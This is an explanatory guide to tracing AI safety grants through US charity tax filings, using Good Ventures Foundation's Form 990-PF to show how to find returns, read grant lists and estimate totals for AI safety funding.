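# Using US charity tax filings to trace AI safety grants

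## What the filings are and which AI safety funders must make them

Charities and private foundations in the United States fund a good deal of AI safety work, which is research and policy work intended to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Most of these funders must file an annual return with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, and federal law lets anyone who asks see it. A grantmaker's return lists organisations it paid and the amounts, including for grants it never announced.

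A tax-exempt organisation owes no ordinary federal income tax on the money it raises and spends for a qualifying purpose, such as charity, education or science. Section 501(c) of the tax code sorts these organisations into numbered types. The two that matter most for AI safety grants are 501(c)(3), which covers charities and foundations, and 501(c)(4), which covers advocacy bodies.

Tax-exempt private foundations still pay tax on their investment income. Good Ventures Foundation, a large funder of AI safety work, is a private foundation that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz co-founded in 2011, according to the OECD's *Development Co‑operation Profiles*. Its *Form 990-PF* for the year to June 2023 lists net investment income of about $1.85 billion and a tax of $25,751,153 on it, at the 1.39% rate the form sets for private foundations.

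### The three legal forms

A private foundation is a charity usually funded by one person, family or company. Because it answers to few donors, it works under stricter rules than other charities. It must pay out a minimum amount each year. On the form, this minimum is 5% of the foundation's net investment assets, minus certain taxes. Good Ventures' required payout for the year to June 2023 was about $197 million after adjustments, and the foundation counted $338 million towards it. A private foundation must also make the names of its large contributors public.

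A public charity is also a 501(c)(3) organisation, but it typically has many donors. Universities and think tanks often have this status, as do most of the US research groups that Good Ventures funds to do AI safety work. Public charities can both make and receive grants, so a reader cannot tell from this status alone whether an organisation gave or received a grant.

A 501(c)(4) organisation may lobby without the limits that apply to charities, so funders who want to support legislation often set one up beside a foundation. Good Ventures Foundation names one on its return, the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, and describes the relationship as "common control". It also answers "No" when asked whether it transferred cash to any noncharitable exempt organisation during the year. The Action Fund's money for that year therefore did not come from the foundation, and anyone tracing its grants has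 to look at the Action Fund's own return.

### Which return each one files

The IRS assigns the return by legal form and by size:

| Return | Who files it |
|---|---|
| Form 990-N (the "e-Postcard") | Organisations with gross receipts normally of $50,000 or less |
| Form 990-EZ (the short form) | Organisations with gross receipts under $200,000 and total assets under $500,000 |
| Form 990 | Organisations with gross receipts of $200,000 or more, or total assets of $500,000 or more |
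| Form 990-PF | Every private foundation, whatever its size |

Gross receipts are everything an organisation takes in during the year, before subtracting costs. An organisation must pass both tests to use the short form.

For example, a public charity that takes in $150,000 during the year and holds $600,000 in the bank must file the full Form 990. Its receipts are low enough for Form 990-EZ, but its assets are too high.

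The same size limits apply to public charities and 501(c)(4) organisations. They are also stable, as the IRS (2018) gave the same figures in a fact sheet published that May. Small organisations may choose to file a fuller return than required.

Private foundations file the same form whatever their size. A family foundation with a few thousand dollars files the one that Good Ventures filed with $5.86 billion in assets, so even a very small foundation has to list the grants it paid. A small public charity may leave almost no public record. A new AI safety group with $40,000 in receipts is allowed to file just the e-Postcard, and ProPublica's free database of returns, Nonprofit Explorer, leaves out e-Postcard filers, according to its *Good Ventures Foundation* page. For a group of that size, the funder's return may be the only public record of a grant.

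### The public inspection duty

Section 6104 of the tax code requires the IRS to make information from exempt organisations' applications and returns available for public inspection. According to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*, an organisation must also show its annual returns and its application for exemption to anyone who asks. It must usually provide copies immediately if the request is made in person and within 30 days if it is made in writing, and it may charge a reasonable copying fee and postage. A request to the IRS may take up to 60 days.

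A reader can also inspect the papers at the organisation's principal office during business hours. The IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns* says this right also covers the separate return on which a 501(c)(3) organisation reports unrelated business income. Good Ventures filed one for the year to June 2023. Few people need to visit or write, because the IRS releases returns in bulk and sites such as Nonprofit Explorer republish them.

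The Omnibus Reconciliation Act of 1987 first required exempt organisations to keep their applications and returns open for inspection, according to FindLaw's *Public Disclosure of Tax Filings of Nonprofit Organizations*. The Taxpayer Bill of Rights 2, passed in 1996, also required them to supply copies.

Exempt organisations must make their filings public, probably because other taxpayers subsidise them and so have a claim to see how they use the money. An exempt organisation keeps money that would otherwise go to the Treasury, and donors to a charity can usually deduct their gifts from taxable income. Donors' own tax returns stay confidential, even when they claim a deduction for the same gift.

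### One grant from donor to grantee

In the year to June 2023, Good Ventures paid $5,160,000 to the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, for "general support". A payment like this involves four steps, which leave very different records.

The return lists Moskovitz as having given Good Ventures $1,911,246,067 that year. Nearly all of it was publicly traded securities, which the foundation received on 15 June 2023, about two weeks before its fiscal year ended. Tuna is not listed as a contributor for the year, but another part of the return lists her and Moskovitz among the managers who have given more than 2% of the foundation's total contributions.

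The filings show who funds the foundation, but they don't link that gift to the grant to the Center for AI Safety, or any particular gift to a particular grant. The securities arrived too late to have paid for most of the year's grants, and the foundation already held about $4 billion when the year began. In the longer series on ProPublica, contributions to Good Ventures rose from $170 million in the year to June 2022 to $1.91 billion in the next, while its charitable disbursements fell slightly, from $344 million to $338 million.

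Good Ventures has hardly any capacity to find grantees and judge proposals itself. Its return lists four directors and officers, each working one hour a week without pay, and no employee who earned more than $50,000. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, stated that Good Ventures had no employees of its own and relied on outside staff for research and other work.

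The law does not require a foundation to report who recommended a grant. The grant list on Form 990-PF has columns for the recipient, its status, the purpose and the amount, but none for who proposed the grant. The return does list $14,374,000 paid to a contractor, Philanthropic Services Corp, for "grant administration", but it does not link that work to any single grant. The entry for the Center for AI Safety does not show whether Open Philanthropy recommended the grant.

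The return records the payment better than any other step. It lists the Center for AI Safety with its address and the grant's purpose and amount. A second line records another $4,025,729 to the Center, also for general support. Both lines are in a list of grants paid that totals $320,936,992.

The Center for AI Safety reports the money from Good Ventures as income on its own return. A public charity's return gives total contributions, but the public copy normally omits the names of large donors, so a reader usually can't tell from it that Good Ventures sent the money. It is better to start tracing a grant from the payer's return.

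A funder's grant database, a list of grants it publishes voluntarily, can fill part of the gap. It can show who recommended a grant, when, and why, none of which has a column on the return. The funder chooses which grants to list, so a missing entry is weak evidence that no grant exists.

### The recommending body and the paying entity

In this report, the recommending body is the organisation that chooses a grant, and the paying entity is the legal organisation whose money funds it. The grant appears on the paying entity's return.

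News reports and grantees' websites often name only the recommending body. "A grant from Open Philanthropy" sounds like a payment by one organisation, but Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* describes a group of entities and several possible payers. Most of its staff work at two entities that make no grants. Coefficient Giving LLC, a limited liability company, employs the people who investigate and recommend grants, and Coefficient Giving Research employs most of the researchers. The money comes from elsewhere:

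- Good Ventures Foundation;
- Coefficient Giving Advisors, Inc, a public charity;
- the Coefficient Giving Action Fund, the 501(c)(4) organisation that Good Ventures' return lists under its old name;
- donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a public charity from which a donor recommends grants.

Good Ventures' return alone therefore gives only a minimum figure for the grants that Coefficient Giving recommended. The shortfall may grow, because The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that Coefficient Giving now seeks other major donors to advise, and their money need not pass through Good Ventures.

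These organizations are legally separate but share leaders. Tuna chairs the boards of both Coefficient Giving LLC and Coefficient Giving Research, and Moskovitz sits on both. At Good Ventures, she is president and he is secretary and treasurer. The legal separation matters for finding a grant on the right return, but readers can infer little from it about whether the payer judges the recommendation independently.

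### The main funders by legal form

The table applies these rules to the funders mentioned most often in AI safety. "Unconfirmed" means that neither Good Ventures' return nor Coefficient Giving's account of its structure shows the funder's legal form. If the funder files its own return, the heading of the latest one will show it.

| Funder | Legal form | Public US return | Where to look for its grants |
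|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures Foundation | Private foundation | Form 990-PF | Its own return |
| Coefficient Giving LLC | Limited liability company | None | Makes no grants; look under the paying entity |
| Coefficient Giving Research | Nonprofit research organisation | Form 990 series | Makes no grants |
| Coefficient Giving Advisors, Inc | Public charity | Form 990, 990-EZ or 990-N, by size | Its own return |
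| Coefficient Giving Action Fund | 501(c)(4) organisation | Form 990, 990-EZ or 990-N, by size | Its own return |
| Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology | Unconfirmed | Form 990 if a public charity, 990-PF if a private foundation | Its own return |
| Longview Philanthropy USA, an adviser to large donors | Unconfirmed | As above | Its own return, or that of a charity that houses its projects |
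| Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to donors | Unconfirmed | Depends on whether it is a legal organisation at all | The return of whoever pays |
| Founders Pledge, which collects giving pledges from entrepreneurs | Unconfirmed | Depends on which national entity pays | The return of the US entity, if that one paid |
| OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the AI company OpenAI | Unconfirmed | Form 990 if a public charity, 990-PF if a private foundation | Its own return |
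| Individuals, such as the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn | Natural person | None | The return of any US charity or foundation that passes the money on |
| UK charities | Charity under UK law | Usually none | UK charity accounts, or a US funder's return if it paid them |
| Companies | Taxable business | None | The company's own announcements |

An organization's or fund's name doesn't reliably show whether it is a separate legal entity. Good Ventures' return names the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants for AI safety among other things, only in the purpose column. The recipients of those grants are Effective Ventures Foundation in Oxford and its US counterpart. The same return lists $769,680 to Effective Ventures Foundation USA for "Longview Philanthropy's collaborative AI policy work". Searching the recipients for either the Long-Term Future Fund or Longview Philanthropy would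 miss these grants.

The Future of Life Institute is the only contributor besides Moskovitz listed on that year's return. It gave Good Ventures $161,864, and the return does not include a reason for the payment.

An individual who gives directly to a research group leaves less of a record than any other funder. The recipient's return includes the gift only in its total contributions, and if the recipient is a company or a foreign charity, there may be no US return to consult. If the same person gives through a private foundation, the foundation's return must list the grant.

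## Finding the right organisation and getting its returns

Tracing a grant starts with identifying the organisation that paid it. Names are unreliable for this because related organisations often have similar names and an organisation may change its name. The Employer Identification Number (EIN), a nine-digit tax number, identifies a US organisation whatever name it uses.

### The steps in order

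1. Find the EIN. ProPublica's *Nonprofit Explorer* has a search by organisation and another by person, and both lead to it. The EIN also appears in the heading of every return. Good Ventures' *Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation*, which is the full title of its Form 990-PF, gives 46-1008520.
2. Check former names and related entities. An organisation normally keeps its EIN when it changes its name, but its older returns carry the older name.
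3. Download the full return. Summary pages give totals but usually leave out the grant list.
4. Write down the date on which the fiscal year ends. Good Ventures' year runs from July to June, so a single year number is ambiguous.
5. Look for an amended return. The heading of Form 990-PF has a box for one. ProPublica warns that its pages may leave out amended returns, and that duplicate download links may mean the organisation filed again. If there are two versions, compare the dates beside the signatures and use the later one.

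Step 2 usually takes the most work. The person search helps, because related organisations often share officers. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, for example, are directors of both Good Ventures and the organisation that files as Open Philanthropy, so searching for either name should find both organisations.

The IRS also publishes a list of organisations that can receive tax-deductible gifts, but it contains only registered names, so a search for a group's trading name won't find it. The IRS's Business Master File extract is more useful for looking up many EINs at once. It is a set of spreadsheets covering all organisations that have received a ruling on their exempt status.

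### The filer named Open Philanthropy

Nonprofit Explorer lists a filer under Coefficient Giving's old name, Open Philanthropy (EIN 81-0737472). This filer is not the main payer of the AI safety grants that Coefficient Giving recommends. The figures below come from ProPublica's pages for Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures.

| | Open Philanthropy | Good Ventures Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| EIN | 81-0737472 | 46-1008520 |
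| Return | Form 990 | Form 990-PF |
| Year covered | January to December 2024 | July 2023 to June 2024 |
| Contributions received | $1,006,674 | $801,237,903 |
| Expenses | $7,291,034 | $377,244,665 |
| Total assets at year end | $21,641,481 | $7,935,504,121 |
| Main activity | Employs research and programme staff | Pays grants |

A reader who stopped at the first filer would see about a fiftieth of the spending.

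Most of the 2024 expenses on Open Philanthropy's return were salaries, which came to $4,841,947. Its five highest-paid employees were programme officers, advisers and a research fellow. All other expenses came to under $2.5 million, less than half of Good Ventures' $5.16 million grant to the Center for AI Safety.

This filer is probably the entity now called Coefficient Giving Research. If so, the next return should show the new name and the same EIN.

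You can't tell the two entities apart by their officers, because their boards overlap. The category on ProPublica's summary page doesn't help either, since it lists Open Philanthropy under "Adult, Continuing Education".

The wording of a grant announcement is a better clue to who paid. Good Ventures' *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* states that the Open Philanthropy Project "recommended" $55 million over five years to launch the think tank, known as CSET. The word "recommended" suggests that another organisation paid, in this case Good Ventures, which published the announcement on its own website. Good Ventures' return for the year to June 2023 lists $17,890,000 to Georgetown for CSET, but does not show whether that payment was part of the launch grant.

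### Where to get the return

Most readers can use ProPublica. Researchers who want many returns can use the IRS's bulk files, which are in machine-readable XML. ProPublica's *Nonprofit Explorer API* documentation describes an interface that lets a program request all the data ProPublica holds for one EIN. Candid, a nonprofit that collects information on other nonprofits, hosts PDF copies of returns and has its own interface. Its *Nonprofit Search API examples* shows that the interface accepts either an EIN or a name.

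| Source | Best use | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| ProPublica's website | Finding an EIN and reading one organisation's returns | Amended returns and some documents may be missing |
| ProPublica's API | Collecting totals for a list of EINs | Its keyword search finds filers, not the recipients of their grants |
| Candid's PDF copies | Reading and citing a full return | Searches inside the PDF can miss words |
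| IRS bulk XML files | Searching the grant lists of many filers | Large downloads, and electronically filed returns only |
| The organisation itself | Getting a recent return that the sites lack | A written request can take 30 days |

For example, ProPublica has the totals from Open Philanthropy's 2020 return but not the document itself, because the IRS had not released it. An organisation only has to supply a return for three years after it was due, so it is better to request one this old from the IRS.

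Candid's PDF of Good Ventures' return is complete and easy to read, but text copied from it contains stray spaces. In the stated purpose of a $762,300 grant to the University of Toronto, "alignment" (research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) becomes "AL IGNMENT", so a search for "alignment" could miss the grant. Reading the whole list or using the XML version is safer.

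The IRS began releasing XML returns in bulk through Amazon's cloud storage in 2016. InfoDOCKET (2016) reported that the first release covered certain forms filed electronically from 2011 onwards. The IRS stopped updating the Amazon copy at the end of 2021 and moved the data to its own website, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2021). Guides and programs that still use the Amazon copy therefore miss newer returns.

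The IRS kept the same monthly format in 2025 and 2026, but it lists 16 XML archives for 2025, compared with 12 each for 2023 and 2024. It splits some months because of their size, and November 2025 has four archives. A program written to download one archive a month would miss four of the 16.

In July 2026 the newest archive was for May, so a return may take a couple of months to appear after the IRS processes it. The list had no archives for 2021 or 2022, so ProPublica is the easier place to look for returns from those years.

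The year in an archive's name is the year of release, not the fiscal year of the returns in it. Good Ventures signed its return for the fiscal year ending June 2023 on 15 May 2024, so that return can't be in any of the 2023 archives.

### Searching every grant list for one recipient

To find out who funded a group, a reader has to search the grant lists of all possible funders. They report their grants either on Form 990-PF or on Schedule I, the attachment to Form 990 that lists grants to US organisations above a set amount.

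The quickest method is to enter the group's legal name in ProPublica's full-text search. The API has a separate keyword search that covers only the filer's name, alternate name and city, according to MindCloud's guide to the API, *Search Organizations*.

The bulk files allow a more thorough search:

- Download every archive for the period, including the extra ones for months that the IRS split.
- Extract the recipient, purpose and amount from each grant list, and the recipient's EIN where there is one. The IRS publishes annotated forms that match the lines of a return to the fields in the XML.
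- Search Schedule I by EIN, then search both kinds of list by name.
- Search the purpose column for the names of projects.

The name search is essential because Form 990-PF has no column for a recipient's EIN. A search by EIN alone would miss every grant from a private foundation, including all grants from Good Ventures.

An organisation's legal name may be very different from its usual one. Good Ventures' return lists Stanford as "The Board of Trustees of the Leland Stanford Junior University" and Oxford under "Chancellor Masters and Scholars". It also lists one grant to the "President and Fellows of Harvard College" and another to the "Presidents and Fellows", so an exact search for either name would miss the other.

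Finding grants to a project inside a larger organisation requires searching returns by grant purpose. For example, Open Philanthropy's grant database entry *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists CSET as the organisation, but the return lists Georgetown as the recipient.

A search can miss even more money when a recipient has changed its name. For the year to June 2023, Good Ventures lists $4,884,384 to Effective Ventures Foundation USA and $13,630,332 to Centre for Effective Altruism USA, both at the same San Francisco address. They are probably one organisation under its new and old names. Searching only for Effective Ventures would miss nearly three-quarters of the combined total, including $250,000 for an office for the Harvard AI Safety Team.

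Some sites list grants by recipient. Grantable's *Georgetown University* page, under EIN 53-0196603, shows 141 funders and $152.9 million in grants for 2024–2025, with Good Ventures the largest funder at $20.4 million. Good Ventures' return gives no EIN for Georgetown, so Grantable presumably matched the grants by name or address, and each match needs checking.

Finding no grants to a group on a site is weak evidence that there were none, because the site may be missing returns. Siviq's *Mirror and Import Coverage* page reports that the site had imported 2,093,111 of the 7,888,903 source files it tracks, with 78,659 import errors. Some of those files may be duplicates, so the share of returns missing could be smaller than the share of files not imported.

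### Errors on grant search sites

Grant search sites are useful for leads, but their figures need checking against the return. Total assets are a good way to match a site's entry to the right year, because two years are very unlikely to have the same figure.

GrantExec, one of these sites, shows Good Ventures making 262 grants worth $312,445,686 in its latest year. The return with the same total assets lists $320,936,992 in grants paid, which is $8,491,306 more.

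The missing money went to individuals. Each of them has an "I" in the return's status column, and the 202 lines with that mark add up to exactly $8,491,306. Twenty-five of those lines, worth $1,712,368 in total, are scholarships under an "AI Fellows Program". A reader who relied on GrantExec would miss this support for AI researchers.

GrantExec also labels this return 2024, although it covers the year to June 2023. All seven years in its table are one year ahead. Lucido, a site for comparing nonprofits' finances and pay, labels the same return 2022, probably because the foundation filed on the 2022 edition of the form. ProPublica labels it 2023, the year the fiscal year ended. Combining figures from different sites by year label could therefore count the same grants more than once.

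Another site, Kindora, labels its newest Good Ventures grants "fiscal year 2026". They include $3,038,300 for the winter 2024–25 cohort of ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, a training programme for AI safety researchers, so they probably come from the return for the year to June 2025. Kindora's other labels fit this reading. For example, it dates a $32,096,856 grant to Malaria Consortium to 2023, while GrantExec lists a grant of the same size in the year whose assets match those on the return for the year to June 2022. If Kindora is a year ahead throughout, it has a newer return than the latest one on ProPublica's page, and the IRS's 2026 files are the place to look for it.

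GrantExec's locations are less accurate than its dates. It puts Georgetown University in Cambridge, Massachusetts, RAND in Palo Alto and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in Berkeley. The return lists the correct cities for all three. The mistakes also affect the site's totals by state. It lists $13,380,332 for the District of Columbia, which is less than the $17.89 million grant to Georgetown alone.

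This seems to have happened because GrantExec attached addresses to the wrong grants. It places one of the Center for AI Safety's grants in "Palto Alto", a misspelling that appears on the return in the address of a different recipient, Convergent Research.

Even an accurate copy of a filing can mislead about where grants went. Good Ventures lists its own Palo Alto address for every individual it funds, wherever they live, so a count by address inflates California's share. This may help explain why Kindora states that 72% of the foundation's grants went to California, while its own table shows only 71.1% for the whole United States. Granted AI counts 476 of 887 grants as going to "California-based organizations", but that figure may include individuals.

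Sites also mix up different kinds of total. Granted AI reports $369.4 million as "grants paid", but that figure comes from the foundation's accounts, which include grants promised for later years. The foundation paid $320.9 million. Lucido shows total expenses of $0 for the same return, although the return lists $423.4 million.

GetHoldings wrongly classifies Good Ventures, a private foundation, as a public charity and shows no data from its returns. This could send a reader looking for a Form 990 and a Schedule I, which private foundations do not file.

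## Reading a private foundation's return

Form 990-PF covers a foundation's income, assets, taxes and spending, and the grant list comes near the end. The other parts help a reader check the grant total, see what the foundation has promised but not yet paid, and find payments that don't count as grants.

The table shows what each part of Good Ventures' return for the year to 30 June 2023 contained. Part numbers can change between editions of the form, so looking for parts by title is safer.

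| Part | What it covers | Good Ventures' entries |
|---|---|---|
| I | Revenue and expenses | Grants of $369.4 million on the books and $320.9 million in cash |
| II and III | Balance sheet and change in net assets | $5.86 billion in assets; $188.2 million in grants payable |
| IV and V | Capital gains and the tax on investment income | $1.81 billion in gains; $25.8 million in tax |
| VI | Yes-or-no questions about activities | "Yes" to grants to individuals and to non-charities |
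| VII | Officers, employees and contractors | $14.4 million to the highest-paid contractor |
| VIII | Charitable work the foundation does itself, and investments it makes for charitable reasons | None |
| IX to XII | The payout test | $196.8 million required; $337.7 million counted |
| XIII | Foundations that mainly run their own programmes | Left blank |
| XIV | Grants paid and grants approved for future payment | $320.9 million paid; $134.7 million approved |
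| XV | Sources of income | $2.2 million in returned grants, among other items |
| XVI | Ties to exempt organisations that are not charities | The Open Philanthropy Action Fund |

The attachments follow. They include the list of contributors, the investment schedules and a table of grants that the foundation has to monitor.

The questions in Part VI quickly show what else to look for. One is whether the foundation paid money into a donor-advised fund over which it or its insiders had advisory privileges. Good Ventures answered "No", so any grants its founders recommended from such funds that year used other money.

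### Two totals for grants

Part I has two totals for grants. The first column follows the foundation's own accounts and shows $369,384,206. The last column, which must be on a cash basis, shows $320,936,992.

The book total is higher because it includes money promised for later years. On the balance sheet, grants payable (money the foundation has promised but not yet paid) rose from $141,349,637 to $188,201,931. That increase of $46,852,294 accounts for nearly all of the $48,447,214 difference between the two totals. The return contains no explanation for the other $1.6 million.

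The cash total is the right one for most questions about AI safety grants, because it matches the list of grants paid. The book total is better for measuring how much the foundation committed during the year.

Cash spending can also exceed expenses on the books. The foundation spent $377.4 million in cash on charitable purposes in the year to June 2024, according to ProPublica's page, slightly more than its total book expenses. Its liabilities fell from $215.6 million to $175.4 million over the same year, so it probably paid off more in old promises than it made in new ones.

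Recipients also return some grant money. The tax return lists $2,202,899 as "return of prior year grants paid", without naming the recipients. The amount listed for a grant on an earlier tax return may therefore be more than the recipient kept.

### The payout test

Good Ventures calculated its minimum payout for the year as follows:

1. The foundation's average investment assets over the year were $4,477,143,273.
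2. The form subtracts 1.5% of this as cash that the foundation needs for its charitable work, which leaves $4,409,986,124.
3. Five per cent of that is $220,499,306.
4. Subtracting $25,922,339 in taxes leaves $194,576,967.
5. Adding the $2,202,899 in returned grants gives a required payout of $196,779,866.

The last step is there because the foundation had already counted the returned money towards the payout of an earlier year.

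Good Ventures counted $337,683,266 toward its payout requirement: $320,936,992 in grants and $16,746,274 in administrative costs. Treating the total as grants would overstate them by about 5%.

The foundation paid out $140.9 million more than it had to. It can carry a surplus forward, and with $129.6 million left from the year before, it had $270.5 million to set against future requirements, more than a full year's minimum. The payout rule therefore did not determine the size of its AI safety grants that year.

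Moskovitz's gift of $1.9 billion in securities had little effect on the required payout, because it arrived two weeks before the year ended and the payout is based on average monthly asset values. Held for a full year, assets of that size would add about $94 million to the payout.

### The columns of the grant list

The list of grants paid has five columns. The first gives the recipient's name and address. In text copied from the PDF, the country codes in the addresses are easy to misread. "AS" stands for Australia and "AU" for Austria. "CA" can mean California or Canada, so a program that always reads it as California would put the University of Toronto in the wrong country.

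The second column applies only to individuals and shows whether they are related to the foundation's managers or large contributors. Good Ventures entered "None" for every individual.

The third column gives the recipient's status in a short code:

- PC is a public charity. Good Ventures also uses this code for many foreign organisations, such as the Effective Ventures Foundation in Oxford, probably because it has judged them equivalent to a US public charity.
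- GOV is a government body, which includes state universities such as Berkeley.
- PF is another private foundation.
- NC appears to mean a non-charity, such as a company or a foreign group without charity status in US terms.
- I is an individual.

The fourth column gives the purpose, usually in under ten words. The fifth gives the amount paid during the year, which may be only part of the award.

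Some recipients have several lines for the same purpose. RAND, a large policy research organisation, has four for "general support". The Federation of American Scientists has two identical lines of $204,119 for a fellowship on the long-term effects of AI and biosecurity. These are probably separate payments, so a reader shouldn't delete one as a duplicate without checking.

The list has no column for dates. It also doesn't show whether a payment is the first or the last of a series, although the next list on the return can help with that.

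### Grants approved for future payment

The second list contains grants the foundation has approved but not yet paid, which total $134,734,105. It has the same columns as the first.

Comparing the two lists can reveal the full size of an award. Northeastern University received $355,870 for a project on interpretable control of AI, and the second list has another $244,130 for the same project. The amounts total exactly $600,000, so they are almost certainly instalments of one grant. Similarly, one of the payments to RAND, $666,667, and a future payment of $1,333,333 total $2 million.

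Four lines on the second list have an AI term in their purpose and total $3,996,591. Most of that, $3,282,841, is for AI policy and governance work at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. RAND has five more lines of general support worth $23,833,333. Neither the Center for AI Safety nor the Horizon Institute for Public Service, another large recipient that year, appears on the list.

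Any total for the year should exclude these amounts. If the foundation pays them, they will appear among the grants paid on a later return, and a reader who added both lists every year would count them twice.

A foundation may also never pay a grant it has promised. The largest amount on the list is $36 million for the US Agency for International Development, which the Trump administration has since cut, as Forbes India notes in its profile of Tuna. Only later returns can show how much of that money the foundation paid.

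The list total is $53.5 million lower than the $188.2 million in grants payable on the balance sheet. The most likely explanation is that the list includes only grants approved during the year, while grants payable also includes money still owed on older grants. The monitoring table, described next, has dates for nine of the listed grants, all within that fiscal year.

### Expenditure responsibility

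A private foundation can fund a company or a foreign group that isn't a charity, but it must then monitor how the recipient spends the money and report on this to the IRS. This duty, called expenditure responsibility, can also apply when the foundation funds another private foundation.

Good Ventures' return has a table of 35 such grants. The foundation made payments on 27 of them during the year, and these match the lines marked NC or PF in the grant list. The other eight are older grants that the foundation was still monitoring or had recently finished monitoring.

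The table gives more detail than the main list:

- the date and full amount of the grant;
- how much the recipient has spent;
- whether the recipient diverted any money to another purpose;
- the dates of the recipient's reports;
- the date and result of any verification.

For some grants, it also gives the date of each payment. Metaculus, a company that runs a forecasting website, received a $5.5 million grant in two equal payments, in May 2022 and January 2023. The list of grants paid in the year to June 2023 includes only the second payment.

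The most clearly labelled AI safety entry is a $257,049 grant to Modulo Research, a British company, for "sharing research findings and advancing safe and beneficial AI". Good Ventures dates the grant to 22 November 2022. When it filed almost 18 months later, it had received no reports from Modulo, and the return includes no explanation. Modulo's is one of 12 entries, out of 35, with no reports, and several of the others date from July 2022.

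For all 35 grants, the foundation answered "No" to diversion but left the verification columns empty. The "No" seems to be based on what recipients reported, and its basis is unclear for the 12 without reports.

Most AI safety recipients on the return are public charities or universities, so they don't appear in the table. For those grants, the return includes no dates and no information on how the recipient spent the money.

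### Adding up the AI safety grants

The return has no category for AI safety, so any total depends on a rule for deciding which lines to include. Searching the purpose column for "AI safety" finds six lines worth $789,988, which is far too low. The search misses, for example, grants for "alignment" and every grant to the Center for AI Safety, because those list only "general support" as their purpose.

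A broader rule includes every payment to an organisation whose purpose contains at least one of these terms:

- "AI" as a separate word, or "artificial intelligence";
- "alignment", including as part of "misalignment";
- "machine learning", "deep learning" or "neural network";
- "language model".

This finds 43 lines worth $24,105,738. The largest, a quarter of the total, is $6,020,919 to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for research on trends in AI and computing. The next two are $2,123,236 for the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and $1,960,000 to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, for the work of Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI.

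The rule picks up grants for AI work in general, so it includes some that a strict reader would leave out, such as one for a university course on the philosophy of AI and another for research on "complementary AI". Both are small, and the total depends far more on whether the MIT grant is included.

The rule also misses relevant projects whose lines lack the search terms. A specialist would recognise three: a workshop on "compute governance" (controlling access to the chips used to train AI), a prize for finding tasks on which larger language models do worse, and a project to create benchmarks for language tasks. Together they total only $475,032.

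General support is a much bigger gap. Nineteen lines on the return give "general support" as their entire purpose, and they add up to $74.4 million, or 23% of all grants paid. Three recipients with substantial AI work account for almost two-thirds of that money:

| Recipient | Lines | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | 4 | $26,666,667 |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in government | 1 | $11,837,990 |
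| Center for AI Safety | 2 | $9,185,729 |
| Total | 7 | $47,690,386 |

These seven lines total $47.7 million. Adding them to the keyword total almost triples it, to $71,796,124.

Calculating the second sum requires information that isn't in the return. The grant to the Center for AI Safety is easy to classify because the whole organisation works on AI safety. But RAND also studies health, education and defence, and Horizon's fellows work on biosecurity as well as AI. The return doesn't show how either divided the money, though the funder's grant database may list the intended use.

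Even this total leaves out the largest AI-related entry on the return, $17,890,000 to Georgetown University for CSET. CSET is a think tank that works largely on AI policy, but its full name contains none of the search terms and the grant's listed purpose is not "general support". As the table shows, the total depends heavily on the rule used.

| Rule | Lines | Total | Share of grants paid |
|---|---|---|---|
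| Purpose contains "AI safety" | 6 | $789,988 | 0.2% |
| Purpose contains any of the AI terms | 43 | $24,105,738 | 7.5% |
| The same, plus general support for RAND, Horizon and the Center for AI Safety | 50 | $71,796,124 | 22.4% |
| The same, plus CSET | 51 | $89,686,124 | 27.9% |

The keyword total is the easiest to reproduce, but it is a poor estimate of the foundation's support for AI safety. The third row is closer, but anyone who quotes it should also name the three recipients and mention that some of their money may have gone to other work. CSET belongs in a total for AI policy, but its place in a total for AI safety is more debatable because much of its work is about national security and competition between countries.

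Some lines are too vague to classify. Four payments to universities, worth $3,443,881 in total, are described only as "research and lab support" and could be for computer science or biology. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, received $3 million for a shared office for people working on the "long-run future of humanity", some of whom presumably worked on AI.

Similar names also make it easy to count the wrong organisation. The return lists $3 million in general support for "ARC Research Institute" in Palo Alto, which appears to be the Arc Institute, a biomedical research organisation. The Alignment Research Center, the AI safety group often called ARC, is listed separately with $1,250,000 and a different address.

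### Grants to individuals

The grant list also includes the 202 payments to individuals, totaling $8,491,306, that GrantExec left out. The foundation has to list such payments on its return, with each person's name, even though a grant database can omit them.

Nine of the lines are prizes, worth $71,500 in total. The other 193 are scholarships, which total $8,419,806 and range from $1,000 to $140,227. Some people appear on more than one line, so there are slightly fewer recipients than lines.

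The AI Fellows Program, worth $1.7 million, is the only scholarship programme with AI in its name. The sums in the previous table exclude it because they cover only organisations. Including it would raise the keyword total to $25.8 million and the total with general support to $73.5 million.

Other programmes may have funded AI work. The Technology Policy Fellowship has 11 lines worth $927,083, and about 70 lines worth some $2.6 million have no programme name, only "educational scholarship" or "research scholarship". A reader could look up the recipients to see what they studied, but many were students at the time. For an estimate of AI safety funding, it is usually enough to give the total and state how much of it is unclear.

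### Payments to contractors

Part VII lists the five highest-paid contractors. A foundation's payments for services don't appear in its grant list, even if the contractor is a charity that also receives grants.

| Contractor | Service | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic Services Corp | Grant administration | $14,374,000 |
| Value Aligned Research Advisors LLC | Investment management | $1,562,165 |
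| Rethink Priorities | Project consulting | $690,000 |
| SLC Management | Investment management | $583,676 |
| Arnold & Porter Kaye Scholer LLP | Legal work | $427,965 |

Philanthropic Services Corp has the same Palo Alto address as the foundation. Its fee was equal to about 4.5% of the grants paid that year, and is the return's main indication of how much the grantmaking cost to run.

Rethink Priorities appears on both lists. The foundation paid it $1,960,000 as a grant for Epoch's work and $690,000 for consulting, a total of $2,650,000. A reader who checked only the grant list would miss about a quarter of this. The return doesn't give the subject of the consulting, so it would be wrong to add that amount to an AI safety total.

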